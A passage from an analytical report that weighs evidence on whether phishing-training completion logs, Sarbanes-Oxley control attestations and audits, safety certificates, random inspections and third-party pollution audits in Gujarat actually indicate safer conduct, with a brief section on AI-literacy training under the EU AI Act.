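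Among employees in the trial who were assigned interactive lessons, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had not. But employees chose whether to finish, so the gap may exist because more careful people are more likely to finish.

Ho and colleagues partly answer the objection that people who complete training may already be more careful. People who completed a static lesson showed no advantage like that of people who completed an interactive one, although the same kind of selection should have been at work. But finishing an interactive lesson meant answering every question, while finishing a static one meant reaching a button at the bottom of the page, so the interactive lesson may have selected more careful people. The researchers leave open whether the benefit would extend to everyone else, and when they compared the groups as randomly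 assigned, no format was consistently best.

### Lessons, threats and reminders

In an earlier trial, employees who were given lessons after falling for fake phishing emails did worse than those who weren't. Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight fake emails. Half the employees saw a lesson page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and did something dangerous, such as entering a password, 27% more often.

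The researchers suspected that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a later survey, 43% of the respondents who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is little more than a guess. The lessons in San Diego did slightly more good than harm, and the harm here may have been limited to one company or one way of presenting the lesson.

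The same trial also tested a much simpler measure, a warning at the top of each fake email. A third of the employees saw a short warning, a third saw a detailed one, and a third saw none. Those without a warning clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for the short warning and 1,289 for the detailed one. The one-line warning cut clicks by nearly two thirds, though the company put warnings only on its own fake emails, so some employees may have learned to treat them as the sign of a test. A training log would not record the use of these warnings.

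Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, then tried to separate the effect of a lesson's content from the effect of the reminder that comes with it. They sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees over about six weeks. Employees who entered their details on the fake website got a lesson page, a warning email the next morning, both, or neither. The warning was copied to their manager and said that a second failure would mean compulsory training.

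| What followed a mistake | Employees who made at least one | Made it in two of the three tests | Made it in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The warning email worked about as well as the lesson, and employees who got both did not do significantly better than those who got one. Almost all of the 25 participants interviewed said they had not gone through the lesson. The few who had read it already knew what it taught. They valued the periodic reminder to stay alert. One described getting through a full inbox by just clicking "Next, next, next".

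Lain and colleagues conclude that people fall for phishing because their attention lapses, not because they lack knowledge. The interviews support this, but the trial did not test a reminder by itself. The warning email also included a threat and went to the employee's boss, either of which might have had an effect.

Making the lesson compulsory did not clearly help. Employees in the warning groups who failed twice had to complete a lesson, but they did not do significantly better afterwards than people who had failed twice and had no compulsory lesson. This comparison involved only a few dozen people, too few to rule out a benefit. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, describes a larger 2019 study at a healthcare organization. The organization sent 20 fake emails to more than 5,400 employees and, after the fifteenth, required training for everyone who had clicked on at least five. The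 training had no substantial effect on their click rates.

If reminders account for most of the benefit, that might also explain why the two Zurich trials disagree. The fake emails came a few weeks apart in the second trial but about two months apart on average in the first, so any extra alertness could have worn off between emails. An employee's behavior would then depend on how recently something had put them on guard, and an annual completion date is a poor measure of that.

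### Why other studies find larger benefits

Most published studies of security training are favorable, partly because many measure knowledge. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) pooled 69 studies. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behavior by about one standard deviation, a large effect. The estimate for behavior was 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. The paper describes this as a "clear inability" of current training to change behavior. That is too strong, because the interval includes worthwhile effects as well as zero, so a benefit for behavior is unproven but not ruled out.

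Laboratory studies also test people under unusually good conditions. In *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026), for example, 51 university students spent 30 minutes on one of two training systems or had no training, then took a 25-question multiple-choice quiz. Volunteers who know they are in a phishing study will read the material and examine every message closely, whereas employees in San Diego typically spent a few seconds on the lesson. A quiz straight after the lesson also doesn't measure how much people later forget. In a 2020 study described by Cybersecurity Dive, people were still better at spotting fraudulent emails four months after training, but not after six.

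Field studies without an untrained group can't show how much of an improvement is due to training. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 related European companies through 2024. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short lesson before resuming normal work. The rate of successful attacks halved within six months of a January baseline. This is encouraging, particularly because the lessons were compulsory, but all the staff were in the program, so the rate might have fallen without it.

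Several things besides learning can make such a rate fall. Some fake emails are much more tempting than others, and in this study their success rates ranged from zero to 36%. If UC San Diego Health had sent its vacation email in January and its Outlook email in June, it could have reported a 94% improvement even if no one had learned anything. Most staff at the European companies are also on leave in July and August, which lowers the number of responses. And people often don't repeat a mistake even when no one points it out. In the second Zurich trial, about two thirds of the employees who entered their details and heard nothing about it did not enter them again during the study.

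A company that compares trained with untrained employees in its own logs can make the opposite error and conclude that training made people more likely to click, because embedded training goes only to people who click. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied the logs of 19,341 university employees across 17 fake emails sent between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email, and so saw a lesson, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked.

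Much of that 11-point gap reflects lasting differences between employees. After adjusting for these and for each person's history, the researchers attribute between 1.4 and 7.1 points to clicking and seeing the lesson. Better-designed lesson pages, such as those that explained how to report a suspicious email, largely removed this effect. These estimates depend on statistical assumptions because the lessons were not randomly assigned, but they are a reason to think some lessons work better than others.

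Random assignment avoids both errors, although a trial can still be too small. Rozema and Davis ran a randomized trial with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company between December 2024 and April 2025. One group watched lecture videos and took a quiz, another also did interactive exercises, and a third received no training until the trial ended. The click rates were 10.6%, 10.4% and 9.8%, and neither clicking nor reporting differed significantly between the groups.

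This is weaker evidence against training than the total number of participants suggests, because only 462 people were in the untrained group. The company needed nearly everyone else to take the course for compliance reasons. Given the published rates, the true effect of training could plausibly be anything from a 2-point fall in clicking to a 3.5-point rise, which includes the small benefit found in San Diego. Training may also have helped somewhat against the most convincing emails, but the untrained group had only about 150 people for each level of difficulty.

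The trials count clicks, which may not lead to harm. *The Utility of Information Security Training and Education on Cybersecurity Incidents* (Kweon et al., 2021) examined security incidents at 7,089 Korean organizations and found that those with more training had fewer incidents. This is a correlation, and organizations that spend more on training may also have better software and larger security teams. A large investment in training could still be a sign of a careful company, even if the training prevented nothing. But the study compared amounts of training, whereas a log with 100% completion shows only that everyone finished whatever training the company chose to require.

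### What 100% completion proves

A full log is good evidence that the company offered a course and that its system recorded every employee as finishing it. That matters if a statute or contract required the training, or if an employee claims not to have known of the risk. But the log is poor evidence that staff behave more safely. In San Diego, employees who were overdue for the annual course clicked no more often than those who were up to date, so raising completion from 84% to 100% would probably have made no visible difference.

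The log is also poor evidence that the company is careful in other ways. Insurers and regulators demand training from careful and careless companies alike, so a full log does little to distinguish them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of careful companies and 85% of careless ones can produce a full log. If a company is equally likely to be careful or careless before the log is considered, a full log raises the probability that it is careful from 50% to only 53%. The lack of a full log lowers that probability to 25%, so it helps an injured person's case far more than a full log helps the company's.

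Custom makes the problem worse because nearly every large company trains its staff, so a company that stopped would look careless in court, even if it spent the money on something that worked better. The judge in the *T.J. Hooper* case worried that a whole trade might be slow to adopt a useful precaution. Security training may be the opposite case, a precaution that a whole trade has adopted even though it does very little.

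Click rates from fake emails are better evidence than completion rates because they record behavior, but the company chooses the emails. In Rozema and Davis's trial, employees clicked on 7% of the emails that raters had judged easy to spot and 15% of the hard ones. A company can therefore lower its click rate by sending emails that are easier to spot. Anyone relying on such a figure should ask to see the emails and, if possible, the results for a comparable group without training.

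A company's technical defenses are a better guide to whether a click will do damage than its training records. Ho and colleagues recommend login checks that require a physical device as well as a password, and password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine website. These can protect even an employee who has stopped paying attention. In a case about a stolen password, proof that every account requires a physical device would therefore carry more weight than proof that every employee had watched a video about phishing.

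Training might have a benefit that click rates don't measure if it leads more employees to report malicious emails, since a quick report can protect everyone else. In the first Zurich trial, about 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email. The San Diego researchers did not study reporting, but Rozema and Davis found that 9.7% of trained employees reported the fake email, compared with 8.9% of untrained ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

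### Training people to use AI

The EU AI Act also made AI training a legal matter. Article 4, which took effect on February 2, 2025, required providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The Act describes AI literacy as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to understand its risks. The article set no course length, test or pass mark. The European Commission told companies in its guidance that they needed no certificate and could keep an internal record of the training they gave. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the duty with a requirement that it and national governments encourage companies to promote AI literacy.

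An AI literacy log would have the same weakness as a security training log, because it would also record attendance. The phishing trials did not test how people use AI, so it is harder to judge from them whether AI literacy training would work better than security training.

Some risky uses of AI put staff in much the same position as phishing emails do. A warehouse employee who approves an AI agent's requests decides quickly in the middle of other work, usually knows the rule, and has learned from experience that most requests are harmless. If inattention is the problem here too, a yearly course will do little, and a warning on the few requests that affect critical equipment may do much more.

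Other risks come from ignorance. An employee may not know that a chatbot can invent a legal citation, or that the company forbids pasting customer records into an outside service. Most office workers have heard about phishing for years, so another lesson teaches them little. Many have had much less instruction about AI, so a first course could change what they do. The phishing results therefore justify testing AI training, but not assuming that it fails.

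A company could run such a test while introducing its course, by randomly assigning half of the staff to take it in January and the other half in June. In between, it would add some requests that nobody should approve to the agent's queue, with a safeguard to stop them from being carried out, and count how many each half approved. Rozema and Davis's company also trained its comparison group after the trial, which allowed it to meet its compliance rules. The requests would need to vary in difficulty and resemble those that cause real accidents, such as switching off a chiller that serves the building next door. Repeating the exercise with the January group a few months later would show whether the effect had faded.

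## Whether signed and audited accounting controls prevented false accounts

A training log shows that staff finished a course. An attestation ought to be stronger evidence, because a named person vouches that a control works and may be held responsible if it doesn't. The largest test of that idea comes from accounting. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after two big American companies, Enron and WorldCom, published false accounts and collapsed. Since then, executives at almost every US-listed company have had to sign statements about their accounting controls, and at many of these companies an outside auditor has to sign as well.

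### Who signs what

Internal control over financial reporting means the checks a company uses to keep error and fraud out of its accounts. At a wholesaler, for instance, the clerk who enters a supplier's invoice should not be able to approve the payment, and someone should count the stock and compare the total with the books. A material weakness is a flaw in these checks serious enough to let a significant error through. A company that finds such an error in accounts it has already published must issue a corrected version, called a restatement.

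Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that, to their knowledge, each financial report contains no significant falsehood. They also accept responsibility for the controls behind it. *SOX 404 Disclosures* (Whalen and Manyak, 2020) notes that executives must sign the official wording unchanged. Careful and careless companies therefore file identical certificates, so the certificate alone does not help tell them apart.

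Section 404(a) also requires management to assess the controls once a year and publish its conclusion. Management must call the controls "ineffective" if they have even one material weakness at the end of the year, but it need not report one that it found and fixed earlier in the year. Under section 404(b), the firm that audits the accounts also examines the controls and gives its own opinion, which is adverse if it finds a material weakness.

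Since November 2004, companies have had to obtain the auditor's opinion if the shares held by outsiders are worth at least $75 million. Smaller companies have had to publish management's assessment since December 2007, but in 2010 Congress permanently excused them from the auditor's opinion. In 2012 it excused many newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, extended the exemption to more companies with revenues under $100 million.

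These rules produced unusually good data for research. Companies filed about 6,700 management assessments for 2021 alone, based on figures in Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022). Later restatements show that some of the assessments were wrong, and exempt companies can be used for comparison. The main drawback is that restatements include only the errors that someone found.

### How often a clean report preceded false accounts

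Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness when they published the false accounts, and that share fell over the period studied. The other 67.6% had declared their controls effective, and their auditors had agreed.

Turning this into a likelihood ratio also requires the share of companies with sound controls that get a clean report. The study does not give that share, but if it is 95%, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.676, or about 1.4. An investor who is 90% sure that a company's controls are sound has odds of 9 to 1. A clean report would raise them to about 12.6 to 1, a probability of 93%.

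The assumption about how often sound companies get adverse reports by mistake hardly affects that result. Even if none did, the ratio would be only 1.48 and the probability would still round to 93%. The assumption matters much more for an adverse report, which lowers the investor's confidence from 90% to 58% if 5% of sound companies get one by mistake, and to 22% if only 1% do. Either way, an adverse report is much more informative than a clean one. Both error rates also fit the overall numbers fairly well. If one company in ten had weak controls, auditors would issue adverse opinions to between 4% and 8% of companies, and the actual share has ranged from 3.5% to 15.9%.

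Restating companies are not typical of companies with weak controls, however. The sample leaves out companies that reported a weakness, repaired it and never published a false figure. Including them would raise the reporting rate above 32.4%. The sample also leaves out companies that did not report a weakness and whose errors nobody found, and including those would lower the rate. A weakness is also easier to recognize after it has caused an error, so some of the clean reports may have been reasonable when the auditors signed them.

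This odd sample may still be the right one for a court, because lawsuits usually start after something has gone wrong. Two thirds of the companies whose weak controls had produced false accounts could have shown a jury a clean report from the relevant year.

Incentives seem to be part of the reason so many reports missed the problem. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed outside capital, were large, used one of the biggest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for other services. Companies were more likely to report one if their auditor had put in more effort or if they had recently changed auditors or managers. Experiments in other industries have tested more directly whether it matters who pays the auditor.

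Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, in *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?*, used confidential data from the US audit regulator and found that auditors also often failed to identify which controls they needed to evaluate. The warehouse test had the same defect, because it omitted the chiller from its list of critical equipment.

### The penalty for candor

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found no sign that companies restating their accounts were treated more harshly if they had hidden a control weakness than if they had disclosed it beforehand. They examined 659 companies that restated between late 2004 and 2010. Before restating, 134 had reported a material weakness and 525 had not, although 314 of the 525 admitted to one afterwards.

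The companies that had given warning generally did worse. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* reports that they were 5–10% more likely to face a class-action lawsuit, 15–26% more likely to lose their chief executive or chief financial officer, and 6–9% more likely to change auditors. SEC action was about 6% more likely, though Rice and colleagues describe that evidence as weaker. They adjusted for the size and length of the misstatement and for the stock market's reaction. The pattern also held among companies that showed signs of misstating their accounts on purpose.

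The likely reason is legal. Investors who sue over false accounts have to prove intent, and executives who have already reported a weakness cannot easily say they knew nothing about it. In the UConn School of Business' *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, Weber said that an early admission also makes a case much easier for the SEC. The property company's AI policy had the same drawback, because it showed that managers had foreseen the accident.

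Some of the difference may have other causes. A board that insists on reporting a weakness may also be more willing to dismiss the executives responsible for it. Companies that gave warning may also have had worse controls in ways that the size of the misstatement does not reflect. But even if these causes explain the whole difference, companies faced no extra penalty for failing to report a weakness, which is a serious problem for a rule that depends on companies reporting their own faults.

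An invented example shows when the incentive to keep quiet is strongest. Suppose a company that ignores a weakness has a 10% chance of having to restate its accounts. After a restatement, investors sue 30% of companies that kept quiet and 38% of those that warned of the weakness.

| What the company does | Chance of restating | Chance of a lawsuit after restating | Overall chance of a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
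| Keeps quiet and repairs nothing | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Reports the weakness and repairs nothing | 10% | 38% | 3.8% |
| Reports the weakness and repairs it | 4% | 38% | 1.5% |
| Repairs it before the end of the year, so need not report it | 4% | 30% | 1.2% |

If a company repairs a weakness quickly, investors lose little by never hearing of it. The penalty mainly discourages companies from reporting weaknesses that would be slow or expensive to repair, which are the ones investors most need to know about. Rice and colleagues studied only companies that restated their accounts, so they could not count the lawsuits that companies avoided by reporting a weakness and fixing it.

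Many small companies report weaknesses in their controls and don't fix them. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) reports that, among companies that declared their controls ineffective for 2024, 69% of the smallest had done so for four years in a row, compared with 11% of the largest. Penalties have been light. According to Whalen and Manyak, the SEC fined four companies in 2019 whose controls had failed for seven to ten consecutive years. The fines ranged from $35,000 to $200,000, less than the $210,000 that the SEC estimated a typical company spends each year on an audit of its controls.

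### Adverse reports as a warning of fraud

The most favorable evidence comes from what happened after adverse audit reports. Many accountants doubted that controls could prevent fraud by senior executives, who can override them. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, tested this using 14,093 auditors' opinions for 2004 to 2007, including 1,488 adverse ones. They looked for accounting fraud that came to light within three years and found 127 cases. These included both government enforcement actions and settled shareholder lawsuits, so not every case was proven fraud.

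The researchers matched companies that had adverse opinions with similar companies without them, by characteristics such as size, losses and sales growth. Fraud came to light at 2.49% of the companies with adverse opinions and 0.92% of those without. A separate analysis of the whole sample showed a smaller but still substantial effect, an increase of 1.24 percentage points on an average rate of 1.60%.

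An adverse opinion therefore indicates a higher risk of fraud, but only roughly. Fraud came to light after only about 2.4% of adverse opinions, and 91 of the 127 frauds had no prior adverse opinion. In the McCombs School of Business' *Sarbanes-Oxley Is a Warning System for Fraud*, McInnis compared the finding to medical research on red meat and cancer: "Even though you double the rate, the overall risk is still low."

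Donelson and colleagues also examined why weak controls and fraud go together. Company-wide weaknesses, such as poorly trained accounting staff or problems with the competence or ethics of senior managers, predicted fraud, but weaknesses confined to one account or process did not. In 27 cases the fraud was already under way when the auditor issued an adverse opinion, but the auditor faulted the area where it was taking place in only five of them. If adverse opinions were just a sign of dishonest management, they should also have predicted frauds that began later, but they did not. The researchers conclude that weak company-wide controls give executives a general opportunity to commit fraud.

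Companies with adverse opinions probably did commit more fraud, rather than just being caught more often because regulators and lawyers looked harder at them. Only three of the 36 legal complaints that followed an adverse opinion mentioned the control weakness, and leaving those three out did not change the result. Companies with adverse opinions also scored worse on a statistical measure of suspicious accounts, which does not depend on anyone having caught the fraud.

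In 18 of the 35 frauds in the matched comparison, the auditor went on to issue a clean opinion before the fraud came to light, which weakens the case for relying on such opinions. Donelson and colleagues suggest that managers may have done enough to satisfy the auditor without fully repairing the weakness.

These results show that an honest report of weak controls predicts harm, but not that compulsory reports reduced fraud, because every company in the sample had to have one.

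### What the auditor adds

Companies below the size threshold publish management's assessment of their accounting controls without an auditor's opinion, so researchers can compare them with companies that publish both. In Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009), companies that had declared their controls effective were 46% more likely to restate their accounts if no auditor had checked the claim. But companies whose controls weren't audited are also smaller and have fewer accounting staff, which could explain the difference.

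The auditor's contribution looks smaller in more recent SEC figures. The restatement rates for medium and small companies exclude emerging growth companies, most of which are recently listed.

| Company size | Must an auditor examine the controls? | Management called controls ineffective, 2021–2024 | Restated to correct a significant error, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | 5.2% | 1.6% |
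| Medium | Yes, with some exceptions | 15.7% | 4.8% |
| Small | No | 41.8% | 5.4% |

Small companies were almost three times as likely as medium ones to call their controls ineffective, but only slightly more likely to restate their accounts. The SEC points out that many small companies have little or no revenue, so their accounts are simpler and there is less to get wrong. Errors at small companies may also go undiscovered more often because nobody tests their controls.

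It is fairer to compare companies just above the threshold with companies just below it, because they should be alike in most respects except the audit. Iliev (2010), which the SEC cites, found that small companies that had to have the audit paid significantly more in audit fees and had lower stock returns than exempt companies of similar size. Iliev concluded that the costs of section 404 probably exceeded the benefits for small companies. SEC staff took a more favorable view in 2011. They found that auditors' tests had generally revealed deficiencies that management had not disclosed, and cited research in which companies with audited controls were less likely to publish seriously wrong accounts.

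The 2020 exemption allowed a better test because researchers could follow the same companies before and after the requirement lapsed. According to the SEC's summary of a 2024 working paper by McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited, many of the newly exempt companies dropped the audit. Their reports of weaknesses and the quality of their accounts did not differ significantly from those of companies still required to have one.

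That is the best evidence that the audit adds little, but it covers only the exempt companies, all of which had revenues under $100 million. They had also built their controls while auditors were examining them, and good habits may take years to fade. Their auditors still had to understand the controls to audit the accounts, so the companies kept some outside scrutiny.

Investors may mistake the two signatures on a clean report for independent opinions. Management and the auditor each learn what the other has found before either publishes, so their reports nearly always match. In several years of data, the SEC found only two cases in which they disagreed. The auditor may have contributed a great deal to the shared conclusion, but the second signature should not count as separate evidence, and neither should a second document from the same compliance department.

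### When inspectors began checking the auditors

Auditors issued adverse opinions on the controls of 15.9% of companies for 2004, the first year of the requirement. By 2010 this had fallen to 3.5%. Companies had probably fixed many of the faults that the first audits exposed. Audit Analytics reports that 28.4% of companies having their controls audited for the first time in 2021 received an adverse opinion, compared with 5.8% of all audited companies. But Rice and Weber found that the share of companies with weak controls that reported the weaknesses was falling in the early years, so some of the apparent improvement came from underreporting.

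In 2010 and 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, began to check whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls. Its inspectors found several deficient audits. The board published a report on them in 2012 and a warning to auditors in 2013. The share of adverse opinions then rose to 6.7% for 2016. Whalen and Manyak attribute the increase partly to the inspections.

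If the true quality of controls did not change between 2010 and 2016, auditors in 2010 reported only about half the weaknesses they would have reported in 2016. This estimate is rough because the leading framework for judging controls also changed in 2013, and auditors who feared an inspection may have become too ready to find fault. Still, the timing suggests that audit opinions are more reliable when someone checks the auditor's work. A clean opinion looked the same in both years, but a company with weak controls probably found it harder to get one by 2016.

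### From false figures to real cuts

Even a control that works may redirect bad conduct instead of stopping it. Suppose a company is about to miss its profit target by $2 million. Its managers could record some of next year's sales early, which would make the accounts false, but accounting controls can catch this. They could instead cancel $2 million of research or advertising. That breaches no accounting control and keeps the accounts accurate, but it may leave the company worse off.

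Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, looked for two kinds of earnings manipulation in company accounts from 1987 to 2005. To detect manipulation through accruals (entries for income and costs not yet received or paid in cash), they measured unusual accruals. To detect manipulation through real business decisions, they looked for unusual patterns in cash flow, production costs and spending on things like research. Manipulation through accruals rose until 2002 and then fell, while manipulation through real decisions had been declining but increased after 2002. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies that only just met an earnings target relied less on accruals and more on real decisions than similar companies had before it.

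The fall in accrual manipulation is some of the better evidence that something in this period made accounts more honest. But it is hard to attribute the fall to the signed assessments and audits of controls, because they began only in November 2004 and the data end in 2005. Executives had also just watched the managers of Enron and WorldCom face prosecution, which may have deterred them. The scandals and the new law affected the whole market at once, so the study has no unaffected comparison group.

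Because of this shift, a researcher who counted only false accounts would have seen a clear improvement and missed the new losses to investors and employees from canceled projects.

### The 2026 proposal to end most control audits

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed to excuse most public companies from the auditor's examination. According to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026), the requirement would apply only to companies that have had a public float of at least $2 billion for two years in a row and have been filing public reports for five years. The proposal was still pending in late October.

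About 1,600 companies would no longer need an audit of their controls, although some are banks that would still need one under banking rules. Altogether, around 81% of companies would be exempt, but they account for only 6.5% of the market by public float. Executives at all the exempt companies would still have to assess and report on their companies' controls.

The SEC accepts that accounts would probably become less reliable at some companies, but argues that lower costs would make up for it. The US Government Accountability Office examined 98 companies that had lost their exemption and found that audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 in the first year, probably only partly because of the new requirement. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that Congress meant the exemption for new companies to be temporary, and that the proposal would make it the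 permanent default for most of the market.

The 2020 evidence gives the SEC only limited support, because the companies in the new proposal are much larger. The SEC argues that larger companies need the audit less, since they have stronger controls and more analysts watching them. But it concedes in a footnote that their controls may be stronger partly because auditors have been examining them. If so, the benefit of the audits would become visible only some years after the audits stopped.

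Exempt companies could still pay for an audit of their controls, but fewer than 6% of those already exempt did so in 2024. The SEC takes this as a sign that most companies think the audit costs more than it is worth to them, but notes that they may ignore benefits to investors elsewhere in the market. A clean opinion from a voluntary audit would probably be better evidence of sound controls than one from a compulsory audit is now, because a company that knows its controls are weak has little reason to volunteer for an audit.

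## Safety certificates, inspections and who pays the auditor

Researchers who study accounting controls can count only the false accounts that somebody discovers. Workplace injuries, factory pollution and deaths after surgery are easier to measure, and for each, researchers have compared a record of care with separate data on the harm.

### Certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for its successor, ISO 45001. To earn the certificate, a workplace had to adopt certain processes but did not have to reach any particular injury rate. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard that Colorado's repealed law recognized, is the same kind of standard.

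Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, which is a selection effect. The researchers estimate that certification itself also reduced the total number of cases by 20%, and cases in which the worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties by 24%.

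These estimates come from matching certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and comparing how much each group changed. This removes the effect of lasting differences between the groups, but not of other changes that happened at about the same time as certification. If a new manager applied for the certificate and replaced the old machinery in the same year, the estimated effect of the certificate might include the benefit of the new machinery.

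*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001*, which compares certified workplaces with 12,297 matched workplaces without a certificate, is less encouraging. Two years before certification, the workplaces that later got the certificate already had a 14% lower risk of a severe accident. At the three-year follow-up their risk was 15% lower, practically the same gap, and their rate of all reportable accidents had not improved either. Safer workplaces may be more likely to apply. Or workplaces may improve while they prepare for the certificate, in which case a comparison that starts two years before certification could miss some of the benefit.

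BSI, a company that sells these certificates, overstates the American research by calling it conclusive proof that such a standard works. The study covered about 300 certified workplaces, and other research found no further improvement. According to Bureau Veritas, another certifier, the certification industry's own association supplied the data on who held certificates. The injury figures came from the government, so this is less worrying than it sounds.

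Certified workplaces are safer on average in both studies, but the studies reach different conclusions about whether certification is the cause. If a workplace starts with 14% fewer injuries than its rivals and certification then prevents 20% of the rest, it ends up with 31% fewer injuries than they have (0.86 × 0.80 = 0.69). Making certification compulsory would reduce injuries by at most 20% in this example, because the 14% difference existed before certification.

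### A certificate with 92% fewer insurance claims

Cyber Essentials is a British certificate for computer security that organizations renew every year. It covers five technical controls, which ICAEW's *How do you become cyber certified* lists as firewalls and routers, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and security updates. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, a UK government official said that organizations with the certificate were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it. IASME's *What are the benefits of Cyber Essentials?* (2025) attributes the figure to research by insurers.

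An insurance claim is a better measure of harm than a click on a fake email, because it usually means somebody lost money. The controls are also specific enough to have an effect. For instance, installing security updates closes holes that attackers already know about. But the figure compares organizations that chose to get certified with organizations that didn't, and it includes no measurement from before certification.

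Selection could account for much of the difference in claims. If certification halved an organization's chance of making a claim, certified organizations must already have been 84% less likely than others to claim (0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08). If certification reduced the chance by 20%, as estimated for OHSAS 18001, they must already have been 90% less likely. If selection played no part, five basic controls would have to prevent more than nine in ten of the incidents that lead to claims.

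The insurance may also distort the comparison. ICAEW notes that UK organizations below a £20 million size limit receive cyber insurance with certification if they certify the whole organization. Organizations without the certificate have to buy insurance, and those that expect trouble have the most reason to do so. If the 92% figure includes the bundled policies, it partly compares small organizations that received cover automatically with organizations that chose to buy it.

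The government also notes that organizations that require their suppliers to hold the certificate suffer fewer incidents through those suppliers, but these organizations are probably careful in other ways too. It adds that 82% of certified organizations are confident that the controls protect them, but this is evidence of belief, like the attestation in the warehouse case. The certificate is probably a good sign when an organization has chosen to get it, but how many incidents it prevents is unknown. Insurers could find out by following the same customers before and after they get certified.

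### Inspections that employers could not choose

California's workplace safety inspectors select some of the sites they visit at random, which removes the selection effect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers detected no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firm survival.

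Employers could not arrange to be on the list, so the inspections probably caused the difference. Injury costs fell by a larger percentage than the number of injuries, which would happen if the inspections were best at preventing serious injuries. Some employers may have discouraged injured staff from filing claims after an inspection, though there is no obvious reason being inspected would make that more common.

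Random inspections prevent injuries, but a court can't tell from the inspection alone how careful the employer was beforehand. The court would need to know what the inspector found.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make audits informative comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and files a report with the state regulator. The penalties look severe, since an auditor who files an inaccurate report can lose its license, and the regulator can cut off water and electricity to a plant that files none.

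But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while properly auditing a typical textile plant cost about $800. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

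The researchers and the regulator changed the system for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random, and ran the new version for two years:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
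3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

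Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust from their boilers, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings in a narrow range just under the limit for 73% of plants, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. A false reading just under the limit let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean.

The table covers all the pollutants. Its last two rows assume that auditors never reported a legal reading as a violation.

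| | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported as legal | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reading reported as legal really was | 66% | 92% |

These figures let us calculate a likelihood ratio from measurements. Under the old system, a clean report was only about 1.5 times as likely for a legal reading as for a violation (1 ÷ 0.65), close to the estimate of 1.4 for a clean report on a company's accounting controls. Under the reformed system, it was about 7 times as likely. Pollution varies from day to day, so some of the remaining disagreement between auditors and engineers may be honest.

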